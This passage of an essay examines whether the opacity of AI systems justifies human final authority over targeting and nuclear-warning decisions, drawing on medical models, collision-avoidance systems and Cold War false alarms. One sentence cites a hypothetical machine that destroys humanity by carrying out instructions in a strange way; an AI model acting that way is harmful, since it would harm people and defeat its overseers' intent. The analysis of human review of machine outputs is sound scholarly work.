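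The objection is weak because it treats being unable to tell from the system alone as being unable to tell at all. People often check a conclusion without knowing how someone reached it. If a stranger claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers. The officer who looked at the video did much the same. In the drone example, the staff could send a second aircraft or ask whether anyone had intercepted radio traffic from a missile unit nearby. If a photograph from the side shows a fuel hose, the commander can call off the strike without learning that the gravel raised the score. Zhou and Greipl recommend this kind of cross-checking against data from another source, as does the ICRC.

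A commander may also reject a recommendation without thinking the machine has made a mistake. Wood and Rebera mention the "naked soldier" cases from the ethics of war, in which a soldier is a legitimate target but is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. Even if a targeting system identified him correctly, an officer could decide not to kill him, and she would not need to understand how the model works to make that decision. This is a real use of final authority, but it does not support premise 4, which is about stopping errors.

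The reply that people can check an opaque system's output against other evidence works only if such evidence exists, and some recommendations leave little to check. Drone footage can show whether a launcher is on a road. But if the system predicts that a militia will attack on Thursday, nobody can observe the attack beforehand, and "strike now rather than wait" is not a factual claim. Zhou and Greipl urge particular caution about systems that make predictions or recommend courses of action.

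The evidence must also be independent: it must bear on the same question without sharing the recommendation's sources or causes of error. A radar image from another aircraft would probably qualify, but a second report based on the same drone footage would not. Independent evidence becomes harder to find as software combines more sources, since the software may already have used the radar image. The ICRC, drawing on Holland Michel's report, worries about systems that merge several steps of analysis, each of which used to involve people, into a single output that the user can only approve or refuse.

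Checking also takes time. Mark Montgomery, a retired US Navy admiral quoted in The Innovator, said that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a human still in the loop. If ten teams shared that work around the clock, each would have about fourteen minutes per target, which may be enough time to look at a photograph but is hardly enough to send a second drone.

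Good evidence and enough time help only if the reviewer examines the evidence, and people tend to accept a machine's output. *Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means* cites the US strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, where publicly available satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the building. By its account, analysts, lawyers and commanders had all approved the target.

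The reviewer also has to decide what to believe when the machine and the other evidence disagree, and part of the objection still holds here. Suppose the army bought the vision model because it finds camouflaged launchers that analysts miss. One day it flags a shape that every analyst takes for a fuel truck. The model may be wrong, or it may have found a launcher that the analysts missed. Their opinion cannot settle this, because the model is supposed to be better than they are at this task. The reviewer would need other evidence, such as a report from someone on the ground or a record of who was right in earlier disagreements. An officer is therefore in a better position to overrule a machine on tasks that people can also do than on tasks where it outperforms them.

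## Whether opacity or unproven reliability is the reason

If an army had a long, accurate record of who was right each time its vision model and its analysts disagreed, a commander could consult it and would hardly need to know how much the gravel in an image had contributed to the model's score. This possibility threatens the whole argument from opacity, because premise 1, that the system is opaque, could be true without the opacity mattering. The real reason to give a person final authority would then be that nobody has shown the system to be reliable, and that reason would no longer apply once somebody had.

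### Treatments that nobody could explain

The best support for this challenge comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than fifty years, though its mechanism is still uncertain. They were right to use both because they had good evidence that patients improved.

Meanwhile, good explanations have led doctors to choose harmful treatments, and measured results have proved a better guide. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast along with muscle and lymph nodes, because a theory of how cancer spreads implied that taking more tissue would prevent more recurrences. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer,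 expecting to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

The same reasoning applies to a hospital choosing between two models for reading scans. If the opaque one finds more tumours, choosing the readable one means missing some of them for the sake of an explanation. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend readable models against the charge that preferring them may be a "lethal prejudice". The same charge could be made against an army that insists on a readable model when an opaque one mistakes fewer fuel trucks for launchers, because the army would kill more drivers.

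The philosophical version of the challenge is called computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process behind them gives trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not anyone can follow it. They borrow four kinds of evidence for this from earlier work on simulations: checks against known answers and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, the system's history of successes and failures, and expert judgment. An army could collect all four for a launcher detector by running it on field trials with real vehicles, testing whether its scores hold up when the images are darkened, logging its performance in each deployment, and having experienced analysts review the results.

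Durán and Jongsma also doubt that examining a model's inner workings would help as much as people expect. Users would still need a reason to trust the accuracy of any program that explains the model's outputs. Durán and Jongsma do count transparency as one useful sign of reliability.

However, Durán and Jongsma still want to keep people in the loop rather than let the machine decide, because somebody has to weigh the risks of acting on a prediction against the risks of waiting, even if the algorithm is transparent. In one of their examples, an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first. So if the challenge succeeds, it removes one argument for human final authority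 but does not affect the legal and moral arguments.

A well-known case from pneumonia care shows a weakness in the medical argument. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die. In the data, patients with asthma were less likely to die than others because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used a model that had learned this pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma, however well the model had scored in tests. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

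A defender of testing can correctly reply that the hospital would have tested the wrong thing, since predicting deaths under normal care is a different task from deciding who needs care. But somebody had to notice the difference first. The researchers noticed it because one of their models expressed the asthma pattern as a rule they could read. A neural network trained on the same data had also learned the pattern, but its accuracy score did not reveal it. Testing can replace understanding only if the testers know which conditions to test, and they often find out by understanding something about the model.

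### Whether people are any more transparent

Staff officers' minds are opaque too, and in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) suspect that critics of opaque software hold it to a standard that no person meets. A loan officer may decide largely on a first impression of the applicant and afterwards give respectable reasons that had little to do with the decision. Zerilli and colleagues still think a machine should explain itself as people do to each other, in a few sentences about what counted most, but they consider a detailed account of its internal workings excessive.

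Psychology gives them some support. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had never made. An intelligence officer who explains why she believed a report may be doing something similar.

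Peters nevertheless thinks that people's reasons have a value that machine explanations lack. Someone who gives a reason often feels bound by it. If an officer says that she rated a report "probable" because two sources agreed, she is more likely to apply the same rule next week, and her colleagues can complain if she doesn't. Her explanation may therefore be a good guide to her later ratings even if it is a poor account of how she reached this one. An explanation program, by contrast, describes a model without changing it. Peters claims only that this sometimes makes people more transparent than machines, which seems fair. The effect probably depends on officers working together long enough to hold each other to the reasons they have given.

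The commander can also ask the officer what would change her mind, send her back to look at the frame again, and remove her if she is careless. She has a reason to be careful before she writes a report because she may have to answer for it. A vision model has no such reason, although the company that sells it may well have one.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people are just as opaque but argues that their opacity is less dangerous. Human brains evolved slowly and work much the same way in everyone, so we have long experience of how people go wrong when they are tired, frightened or ambitious. AI systems differ from one another in their data and goals, and they change fast. Hill's most dramatic example is a machine that destroys humanity while carrying out its instructions in some strange way, but the argument holds without it, because a new version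 of the vision model could fail in ways the old one never did.

This is a good reply to the double-standard objection, but it concedes a lot to those who care only about reliability. Hill accepts that there might be no relevant difference between AI and humans if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and people had observed it long enough to predict it. On this account, opacity matters because AI lacks a track record.

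People do not all make the same mistake at the same time, even if, as Hill says, they think alike. Two analysts looking at the same blurred frame may disagree about it. If a model mislabels that frame, twenty headquarters running copies of the model will all receive the same wrong label. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave everyone worse off than noisy, independent judges would, because its failures coincide.

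An army might reduce this problem by buying different models, but it is less clear by how much. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that language models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the error was the forecast minus the outcome, and every model faced the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw in their reasoning. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that such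 findings depend on what one assumes independence looks like, and on which models and questions one compares. Identical copies of a model certainly fail together. But officers who went to the same staff college also share errors, so claims about different models need a human baseline, which these correlations do not include.

### How many tests it takes

If reliability is what matters, someone has to show it, and there is a simple way to calculate how much testing that takes. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, the trials are independent, and they are representative of the conditions of use. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

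(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have never had a disaster with a particular operation. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can be 95 per cent confident only that the death rate is below about 3 per cent.

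To show in the same way that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes the rule as pessimistic, and more so when someone combines several such limits, as an engineer might for a sensor, a radio link and the software that reads them.

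The formula assumes that the thirty thousand trials are independent. A computer can score that many labelled pictures in an afternoon, but if they are all frames from one flight over one valley, in the same light and with the same trucks, they provide little more evidence than a handful of independent trials.

Nuclear warning models are hard to test for both misses and false alarms, but for different reasons. A miss can happen only during an attack, and the only nuclear attacks in history were by American bombers in August 1945, before any of today's warning satellites or radars existed. Developers therefore can't test whether a model would detect a nuclear missile attack using data from a real one. False alarms are easier to test for, because on any day without an attack, every alarm is false. But if each such day counts as one trial, 30,000 trials without a false alarm would take 82 years,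 and would show only that false alarms come less than about once in 27 years. If developers retrain the model during that time, they may have to start counting again. Peacetime days are also a poor sample of the days that matter most, when a conventional war is under way and many missiles are in the air.

Simulated attacks could easily supply enough test cases, but the Arms Control Association's worry that a model might learn patterns peculiar to the simulations applies to testing as well as training. A million simulated attacks based on the same assumptions about how an enemy's missiles fly show that the model works if those assumptions are right. They provide very little evidence about whether the assumptions are right, however many are run.

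Representative trials are hard to get for ordinary targeting too, because the enemy has some control over the conditions. Suppose a vision model never misidentifies vehicles in the open but misidentifies one in ten of those under camouflage nets. If one vehicle in a thousand is under a net during testing, the model's overall error rate is 1 in 10,000. If the enemy then learns of this weakness and puts nets over half of its vehicles, the error rate rises to 1 in 20, five hundred times the tested figure, with no change to the software. Diseases also change, but nobody is changing them to defeat a particular hospital's software. This is the most important difference between medicine and command, and it limits how far the aspirin example applies.

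### Machines that already have the last word

People have given machines more authority in aviation than they usually do in medicine. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates how soon they will come dangerously close, and issues instructions to the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

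On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The automated collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The air traffic controller, who was working alone and did not know about these instructions, told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew followed his instruction, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and the two aircraft collided as both descended. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The rules at the time left some doubt about which instruction took priority. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

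A human with authority over the machine's advice caused harm here because his information was older and poorer than the machine's. The pilots who obey TCAS today cannot follow its calculation in the seconds they have. Its engineers can, because people wrote its rules, but the pilots' obedience does not depend on that. Its successor, ACAS X, takes its advice from large tables of computer-optimised numbers, which are much harder to read as rules. Standards bodies approved it in 2018 after its developers tested it in enormous numbers of simulated encounters. Simulation is more convincing here than in nuclear warning because the developers could base the encounters on radar recordings of real traffic.

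Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It acts without waiting for the pilot's approval, because the pilot may have fainted in a hard turn. A student pilot did so over Arizona in 2016, and the system recovered his jet. Its designers set it to act later than almost any conscious pilot would, so that it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. The pilot can also override it, so the arrangement is human on the loop, and the machine's decision is final only when the pilot does nothing. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

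Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis. The company reported that, given one random patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model would score the first higher 76 to 83 per cent of the time. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported testing it on about 38,000 hospital stays and finding a figure of 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for chance. At the alert level they examined, the model raised an alarm in 18 per cent of all stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

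Later results were mixed. In a randomised trial at a Cleveland hospital, emergency patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts got antibiotics about forty minutes sooner than other patients. But in 2024 Michigan researchers found that the model's ranking was right 87 per cent of the time if they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, and 53 per cent if they counted only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Epic has since released a version that hospitals can train on their own patients' data.

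The Epic model was opaque to the hospitals, partly because the company kept its workings secret. Yet researchers found its weakness by comparing its alerts with what happened to patients, which can be done with any black box. The hospitals' mistake was to rely on the developer's figures without testing the model on their own wards. This supports the view that reliability matters more than opacity. It also shows that a vendor's test may be a poor guide to performance elsewhere, even when no enemy is interfering.

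Collision avoidance is a much narrower task than diagnosing sepsis. Whether two aircraft are about to collide depends on their positions and speeds, and the answer is the same in every country, while hospitals differ in their patients and even in how they define sepsis. Engineers can also test an automatic pull-up by flying a jet at a mountain with a pilot ready to take over. Both fields get frequent feedback that exposes errors, from daily air traffic and from thousands of sepsis patients a year. In *Nukes and AI*, the host of the ChinaTalk podcast says he would already choose a self-driving taxi over an average human driver. Those taxis also get frequent feedback, since they drive every day and people notice when they crash.

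A lack of time to check a machine's warning is only sometimes a reason to follow it. A doctor has time to examine the patient before acting on a sepsis alert, so a bad alert mostly wastes her attention. A pilot has no time to get a second opinion on a cockpit warning. That is a good reason to follow it, but only because the system is well tested and an unnecessary climb does so little harm. A leader facing a nuclear warning might also have only minutes, but that is no reason to follow it, because nobody has shown that the warning system is reliable and an unnecessary launch would do practically unlimited harm.

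*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* similarly lists conditions that make an application of AI less risky. They include low stakes, commercial experience with similar products, time for people to review the output, a clear ground truth, the ability to carry on without the AI if it fails, and an independent way to limit the damage. Predicting which part of a missile will wear out next meets nearly all of these conditions, while judging whether an enemy intends to attack meets almost none. The article describes judgments of intent as inherently risky for AI.

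### Where opacity still matters

Transparent systems can have unproven reliability too. In civil aviation, a common target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than three centuries of continuous flight by a thousand aircraft. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability such software needs. Littlewood finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels anyone can claim on scientific grounds are fairly modest. Both papers are about software in general, including programs whose every line an engineer can read.

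Engineers supplement testing by reading the code, tracing each requirement to the lines that carry it out, and sometimes proving mathematically that a certain failure cannot happen. These methods don't yield a failure rate, but they can give engineers good reason to believe that a program will behave in untested conditions as it did in the tests. Little evidence of this kind is available for a large neural network, because nobody can read its learned rule. Its developers have to rely on trials, and if representative trials are unavailable, they have very little evidence of how it will behave.

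The challenge from medicine is about half right. Where people can test a system thoroughly under the conditions of its actual use, opacity is a weak reason for a human veto, and sometimes a veto makes things worse, as it did at Überlingen. Opacity matters most where testing cannot show that the system is reliable, because understanding how it works would then be the best remaining evidence. Nuclear warning is the clearest case. Targeting an enemy who adapts falls in between, since armies can test a good deal but can never be sure that the results still hold.

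Even there, a person is not necessarily more reliable than the machine. Nobody has tested presidents on 30,000 nuclear attacks either, so their judgment in the few minutes they would have to decide is as unproven as any model's. The case for giving them final authority must therefore rest on something other than a better record. In ChinaTalk's discussion, Chris McGuire, a former State Department arms control expert, suggests that keeping the president's decision has little downside for the United States, while removing it would add a great deal of risk. Whether that is true depends on what happens when a launch requires the same judgment from a president and a model, both unproven.

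## How a human veto guards against error

Requiring both a president and a model to approve a launch can make a mistaken launch much less likely, even if neither has a proven record. The reduction depends on whether they make mistakes for the same reasons, and a hypothetical warning system shows how large the difference can be.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the chance of a missile attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99.9 per cent of attacks, and on one quiet day in a thousand it raises a false alarm. This sounds like an excellent sensor. But a million days will bring, on average, one attack and about a thousand false alarms. When the sensor raises an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is

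0.000000999 / (0.000000999 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 per cent. The sensor hardly ever overlooks an attack, but attacks are so much rarer than its mistakes that nearly every alarm is a mistake.

If a second sensor of equal quality works in a completely different way, so that a false alarm in one makes a false alarm in the other no more likely, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days (0.001 × 0.001). That is about as often as an attack occurs, so when both raise an alarm, the chance of an attack is about 50 per cent. Requiring both alarms also means missing slightly more attacks, about two in a thousand instead of one.

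The improvement depends almost entirely on the sensors being independent. Suppose a tenth of false alarms have a common cause that affects both sensors, such as a faulty computer that handles both signals. The two sensors then raise a false alarm together on about one day in 10,000, and a double alarm means a real attack only about 1 per cent of the time. Even if the common cause accounts for one false alarm in a thousand, a double alarm is real about 33 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the sensors are independent. With three independent sensors, a triple alarm would be real 99.9 per cent of the time, but a third sensor connected to the same faulty computer would add almost nothing.

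The same calculation applies to human approval. The sensor is 999 times as likely to raise an alarm during an attack as on a quiet day, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 999. An officer who sees only the alarm, and approves it because it is on her screen, would approve a false alarm as readily as a real one, so her approval leaves the odds unchanged. Ten more officers of any rank looking at the same screen would not change them either. If she telephones a radar station that has its own view of the sky, the radar evidence does change the odds. Independent evidence protects against error more than another approval does, and the approval is useful mainly because it gives somebody the time and the duty to look for that evidence.

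The officer's knowledge of the world is also evidence. The one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear attack applies to an ordinary day. If the two countries are already at war and the chance that day is one in a thousand, a single alarm means a real attack about half the time, even with the same sensor. The officer would therefore be right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but if she wrongly believed there was a crisis, she would be more likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack.

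### When review is worth its cost

Good evidence tells an officer whether to believe a recommendation. Whether an army should have her review it at all depends on costs as well. One inequality weighs the errors she stops against the costs she adds. Let

- p be the share of the system's recommendations to act that are correct,
- r the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects,
- s the share of correct recommendations that she rejects,
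- F the loss from acting wrongly,
- M the loss from wrongly failing to act, and
- D the average cost of the delay per recommendation.

Out of all recommendations, a share (1 − p)r are wrong ones that she stops, each of which saves F. A share ps are correct ones that she blocks, each of which costs M. Review therefore helps when

(1 − p)rF > psM + D.

Suppose the vision model in the drone example is right nine times in ten (p = 0.9), and the reviewer catches half of its errors (r = 0.5) but wrongly rejects a tenth of its correct recommendations (s = 0.1). If the delay from review does no harm, the condition is 0.05F > 0.09M, or F > 1.8M. The army should keep the reviewer only if it considers bombing a fuel truck more than 1.8 times as bad as letting a launcher escape. If the delay from each review does a hundredth as much harm as letting a launcher escape, the threshold rises to 2 times.

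The threshold for F rises much further if the model improves. With p = 0.99 and the same reviewer, F must exceed 19.8M. A useful reviewer can therefore begin to do more harm than good without getting worse at her job, because there are fewer errors for her to catch. She may also get worse, since people often accept wrong advice from a machine that is usually right, and r would then fall as p rose.

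Opacity can affect the inequality only indirectly, by making p harder to establish and by lowering r if the reviewer has nothing else to go on. A reviewer with no grounds for a decision might as well toss a coin, which makes r and s equal. If delay does no harm, the condition then reduces to (1 − p)F > pM. This is also the condition under which acting on the model's recommendations does more harm than good on average, so the army would do better to switch the model off than to toss a coin over its output. To do better than both following the model and ignoring it, a reviewer has to reject wrong recommendations at a higher rate than correct ones.

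Nuclear warning is at the other extreme. If a state treated every alarm from the single invented sensor as a recommendation to launch, p would be about 0.001. The same reviewer would then help unless failing to retaliate were about 5,000 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. But a reviewer who helps may still approve too many mistaken launches. The sensor raises a false alarm about once in a thousand days, so a reviewer who stopped half of its false alarms would approve a mistaken launch about every five and a half years. One who stopped 99 in 100 would approve one about every 274 years, which is still far too often.

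### The alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1983

Officers have faced this problem, and in the best-known cases they rejected a warning before anyone had explained it. On 5 October 1960, an early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the reported certainty as 99.9 per cent. The radar had picked up its own signals bouncing off the rising moon. Whatever the figure measured, it was plainly not a reliable estimate of the chance that an attack was under way.

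Accounts differ on how NORAD found out. In Time's *television actuals*, which describes a televised re-creation of the night, the commander notices that the computers showed no launch point for the objects and predicted no impact points. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling, an officer named Slemon asks where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is and learns that he is in New York for a United Nations meeting. RTVI, a Russian-language outlet, summarises an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando in which the radar station itself identified the echoes before NORAD had informed the president. These accounts may all be partly true. Khrushchev's visit is the only evidence in them from outside the warning system. It was good evidence, since Moscow was unlikely to bomb a country while its own leader was there, but the claim that it settled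 the matter has the weakest source.

The 1979 alarm is much better documented. On 9 November, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, and the same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a second-hand account by Robert Gates, later director of the CIA. In that account, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he meant to call President Carter, he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed no launches.

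Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave Carter a calmer account within two weeks, in a memorandum released with Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officials had noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds and had judged the attack false in less than six minutes, without calling the emergency conference that includes the president. The warning satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites had produced no data matching the launches on the display, and the radars had detected none of the 200-odd submarine missiles supposedly on their way. Staff could see this because critical information also reached them directly from the sensors, bypassing the NORAD display. Brown praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes", and in this case the separate sensor data gave people their reason to override the computer.

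The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the usual explanation, that a technician mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer. The National Security Archive calls press reports of a wrong tape a distortion. By its account, software that simulated an attack to test the computers had somehow got into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that the precise failure could not be replicated. Engineers never fully established the cause, but the officers did not need to know it to reject the warning correctly, because they had other evidence that the display was wrong.

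On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported five American missiles. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five, and he did not report the warning to his superiors as an attack. In later interviews he said that the radar operators had seen nothing either, but his main evidence was a general idea of what a first strike would look like. This was a sensible reason for doubt, but much weaker than the evidence in 1979, when radars showed no missiles. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers reasoned as Petrov did could have exploited it by starting with a few missiles.

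It is also unclear how close the world came to war. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that a report from Petrov *could* have led the Soviet leadership to order immediate retaliation. Orlando, quoted by RTVI, thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch given the tension at the time, but neither claim can be tested.

### Why three successes are not a success rate

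These three stories would be weak evidence that people stop machine errors even if someone had picked them at random, though they often appear as proof. Three successes in a row are compatible with people failing nearly two times in three, because a 63% failure rate would still produce such a run about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05).

The famous cases are not a random sample. They are famous because they were frightening and ended well, and a failure might have left few people to write about it. There were many other alarms. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon misidentified an object in space as a submarine-launched missile. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, took the call at four in the morning and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980,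 four months after the famous simulated attack, testers at a new radar site ran a simulation and the system again identified a simulated target as real, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). NORAD convened a conference to assess it.

The forgotten false alarms add to the human veto's successes, but they also show people acting on false information. On 3 June 1980, a NORAD computer began putting 2s in place of zeros in its routine messages, which then reported first 2 and later 200 submarine missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Three days later, almost the same data appeared, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some crews started their engines again. The sensors showed nothing unusual, so commanders went no further. Whether this was a success depends on whether one counts only launches or every mistaken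 step toward war.

Circumstances also affect whether people doubt a false alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes some of the initial scepticism in November 1979 to fairly calm relations between Washington and Moscow. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or if tensions had been high. A real test launch would have shown up on the radars, which would then have supported the alarm instead of giving the officers their best evidence against it.

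A computer fault in one superpower could also cause what looked like a separate warning in the other. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked what would happen if Soviet officers saw American forces go on alert and mistook it for preparation to attack. A US defence official would not rule out a chain reaction and hoped that the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

### One approval at the end of an automated chain

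During the Cold War alarms, people stood at several points between the sensors and the president, and some had their own sources of information. In the fully automated chain that Herbert Lin describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, none of these people remain, and a national leader must approve or reject the software's recommendation with no other information.

Opacity does damage when it hides from the leader whether the evidence behind a recommendation comes from one source or two. In the invented sensor example, a recommendation deserves 50 per cent confidence if the software correctly combines two independent sensors, but only about 1 per cent if the sensors share a faulty component. The leader sees the same words on the screen either way and cannot work out from them which case applies. In the older arrangement, someone could call the radar station to check.

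Lin adds that an AI whose task was to combine all early-warning data would almost certainly have treated the 1979 attack as real. A realistic training tape is designed to contain everything the sensors would report in a real attack, so someone has to look outside the data to see that the attack is false. Brown's account suggests a qualification, because in 1979 the real satellites and radars were reporting correctly and only the NORAD display was wrong. Software that received its data through the affected computer would have reported an attack, but software with separate connections to the sensors could have detected the conflict, perhaps faster than the staff did. The staff caught the error by comparing two channels, and a machine can make that comparison if its designers think to provide both. People's main advantage was that they could also consider things nobody had planned for, such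 as Khrushchev's travels.

Some of the AI that armed forces are developing could reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile. Other software could detect unusual readings that indicate a broken sensor. If such a filter cut the hypothetical sensor's false alarms by nine-tenths without missing more attacks, an alarm would mean a real attack about 1 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent. But a second independent sensor would raise the figure to 50 per cent, so even a very good filter would be a poor reason to give up a separate source.

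A state can lose that source without automating the chain itself. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, told an audience in Washington on 11 September that the most consequential nuclear risks may come from AI that changes the information around a decision, speeds up the decision and shapes "what commanders believe to be true", rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons. The Pentagon is already concentrating on uses that could have these effects, such as intelligence analysis and planning, while AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat", according to Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

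Shanahan's warning matters because an officer uses background beliefs to judge an alarm. If a month of inaccurate AI summaries has convinced her that the chance of an attack today is one in a thousand, when it is one in a million, she will judge an alarm 50 per cent likely to be real when the correct figure is 0.1 per cent. She might never connect this mistake with the summaries. An enemy could also cause such a mistake deliberately. Shanahan had warned a year earlier that adversaries could fake audio or video of leaders making statements in a crisis, which would corrupt the kind of outside evidence an officer might use to check an alarm.

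One precedent is VRYAN, a much simpler computer program that the Soviet Union built to estimate the risk of an American first strike. As Schwartz and Horowitz recount, officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. The program's bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. VRYAN had no authority to launch anything, but it gave officials what looked like independent support for their suspicions.

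Staff who share a model think less independently of each other. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that this removes the differences in thinking that let people notice what a shared model cannot detect. If three officers agree after reading summaries from the same model, their commander has something closer to one opinion than three independent ones.

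### The case for speed and certain retaliation

Some strategists think delay could be fatal. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to respond that a first strike might destroy American command before anyone could order retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz quote their conclusion that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Lowther and McGiffin want to prevent war, since an enemy who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to attack.

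The worry about time is reasonable. Brzezinski estimated in 1979 that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and officials needed nearly six to reject the alarm formally. Orlando, who opposes automated launch, accepts that newer weapons could cut that time to three minutes. A leader might then have to choose between acting on unchecked evidence and losing the chance to act.

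Automation, however, does not improve the evidence. Suppose a state connects its missiles to the two invented sensors and removes the people. If a tenth of false alarms affect both sensors, the system will launch by mistake about once in 10,000 days, or every 27 years. Suppose also that without automation, an attack would come once in a million days. Over that period, even if the system deterred every attack, it would prevent one and make about a hundred mistaken launches. With completely independent sensors, it would make about one mistaken launch for each attack it prevented. The real numbers are unknown, but deterrence can at most remove the existing danger of attack, while the danger of a mistaken launch depends on how well the sensors work.

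Lowther and McGiffin have a better argument if the system acts after an attack instead of on a warning. The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, in the 1980s. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost its link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. According to the National Security Archive, the few people there could then launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

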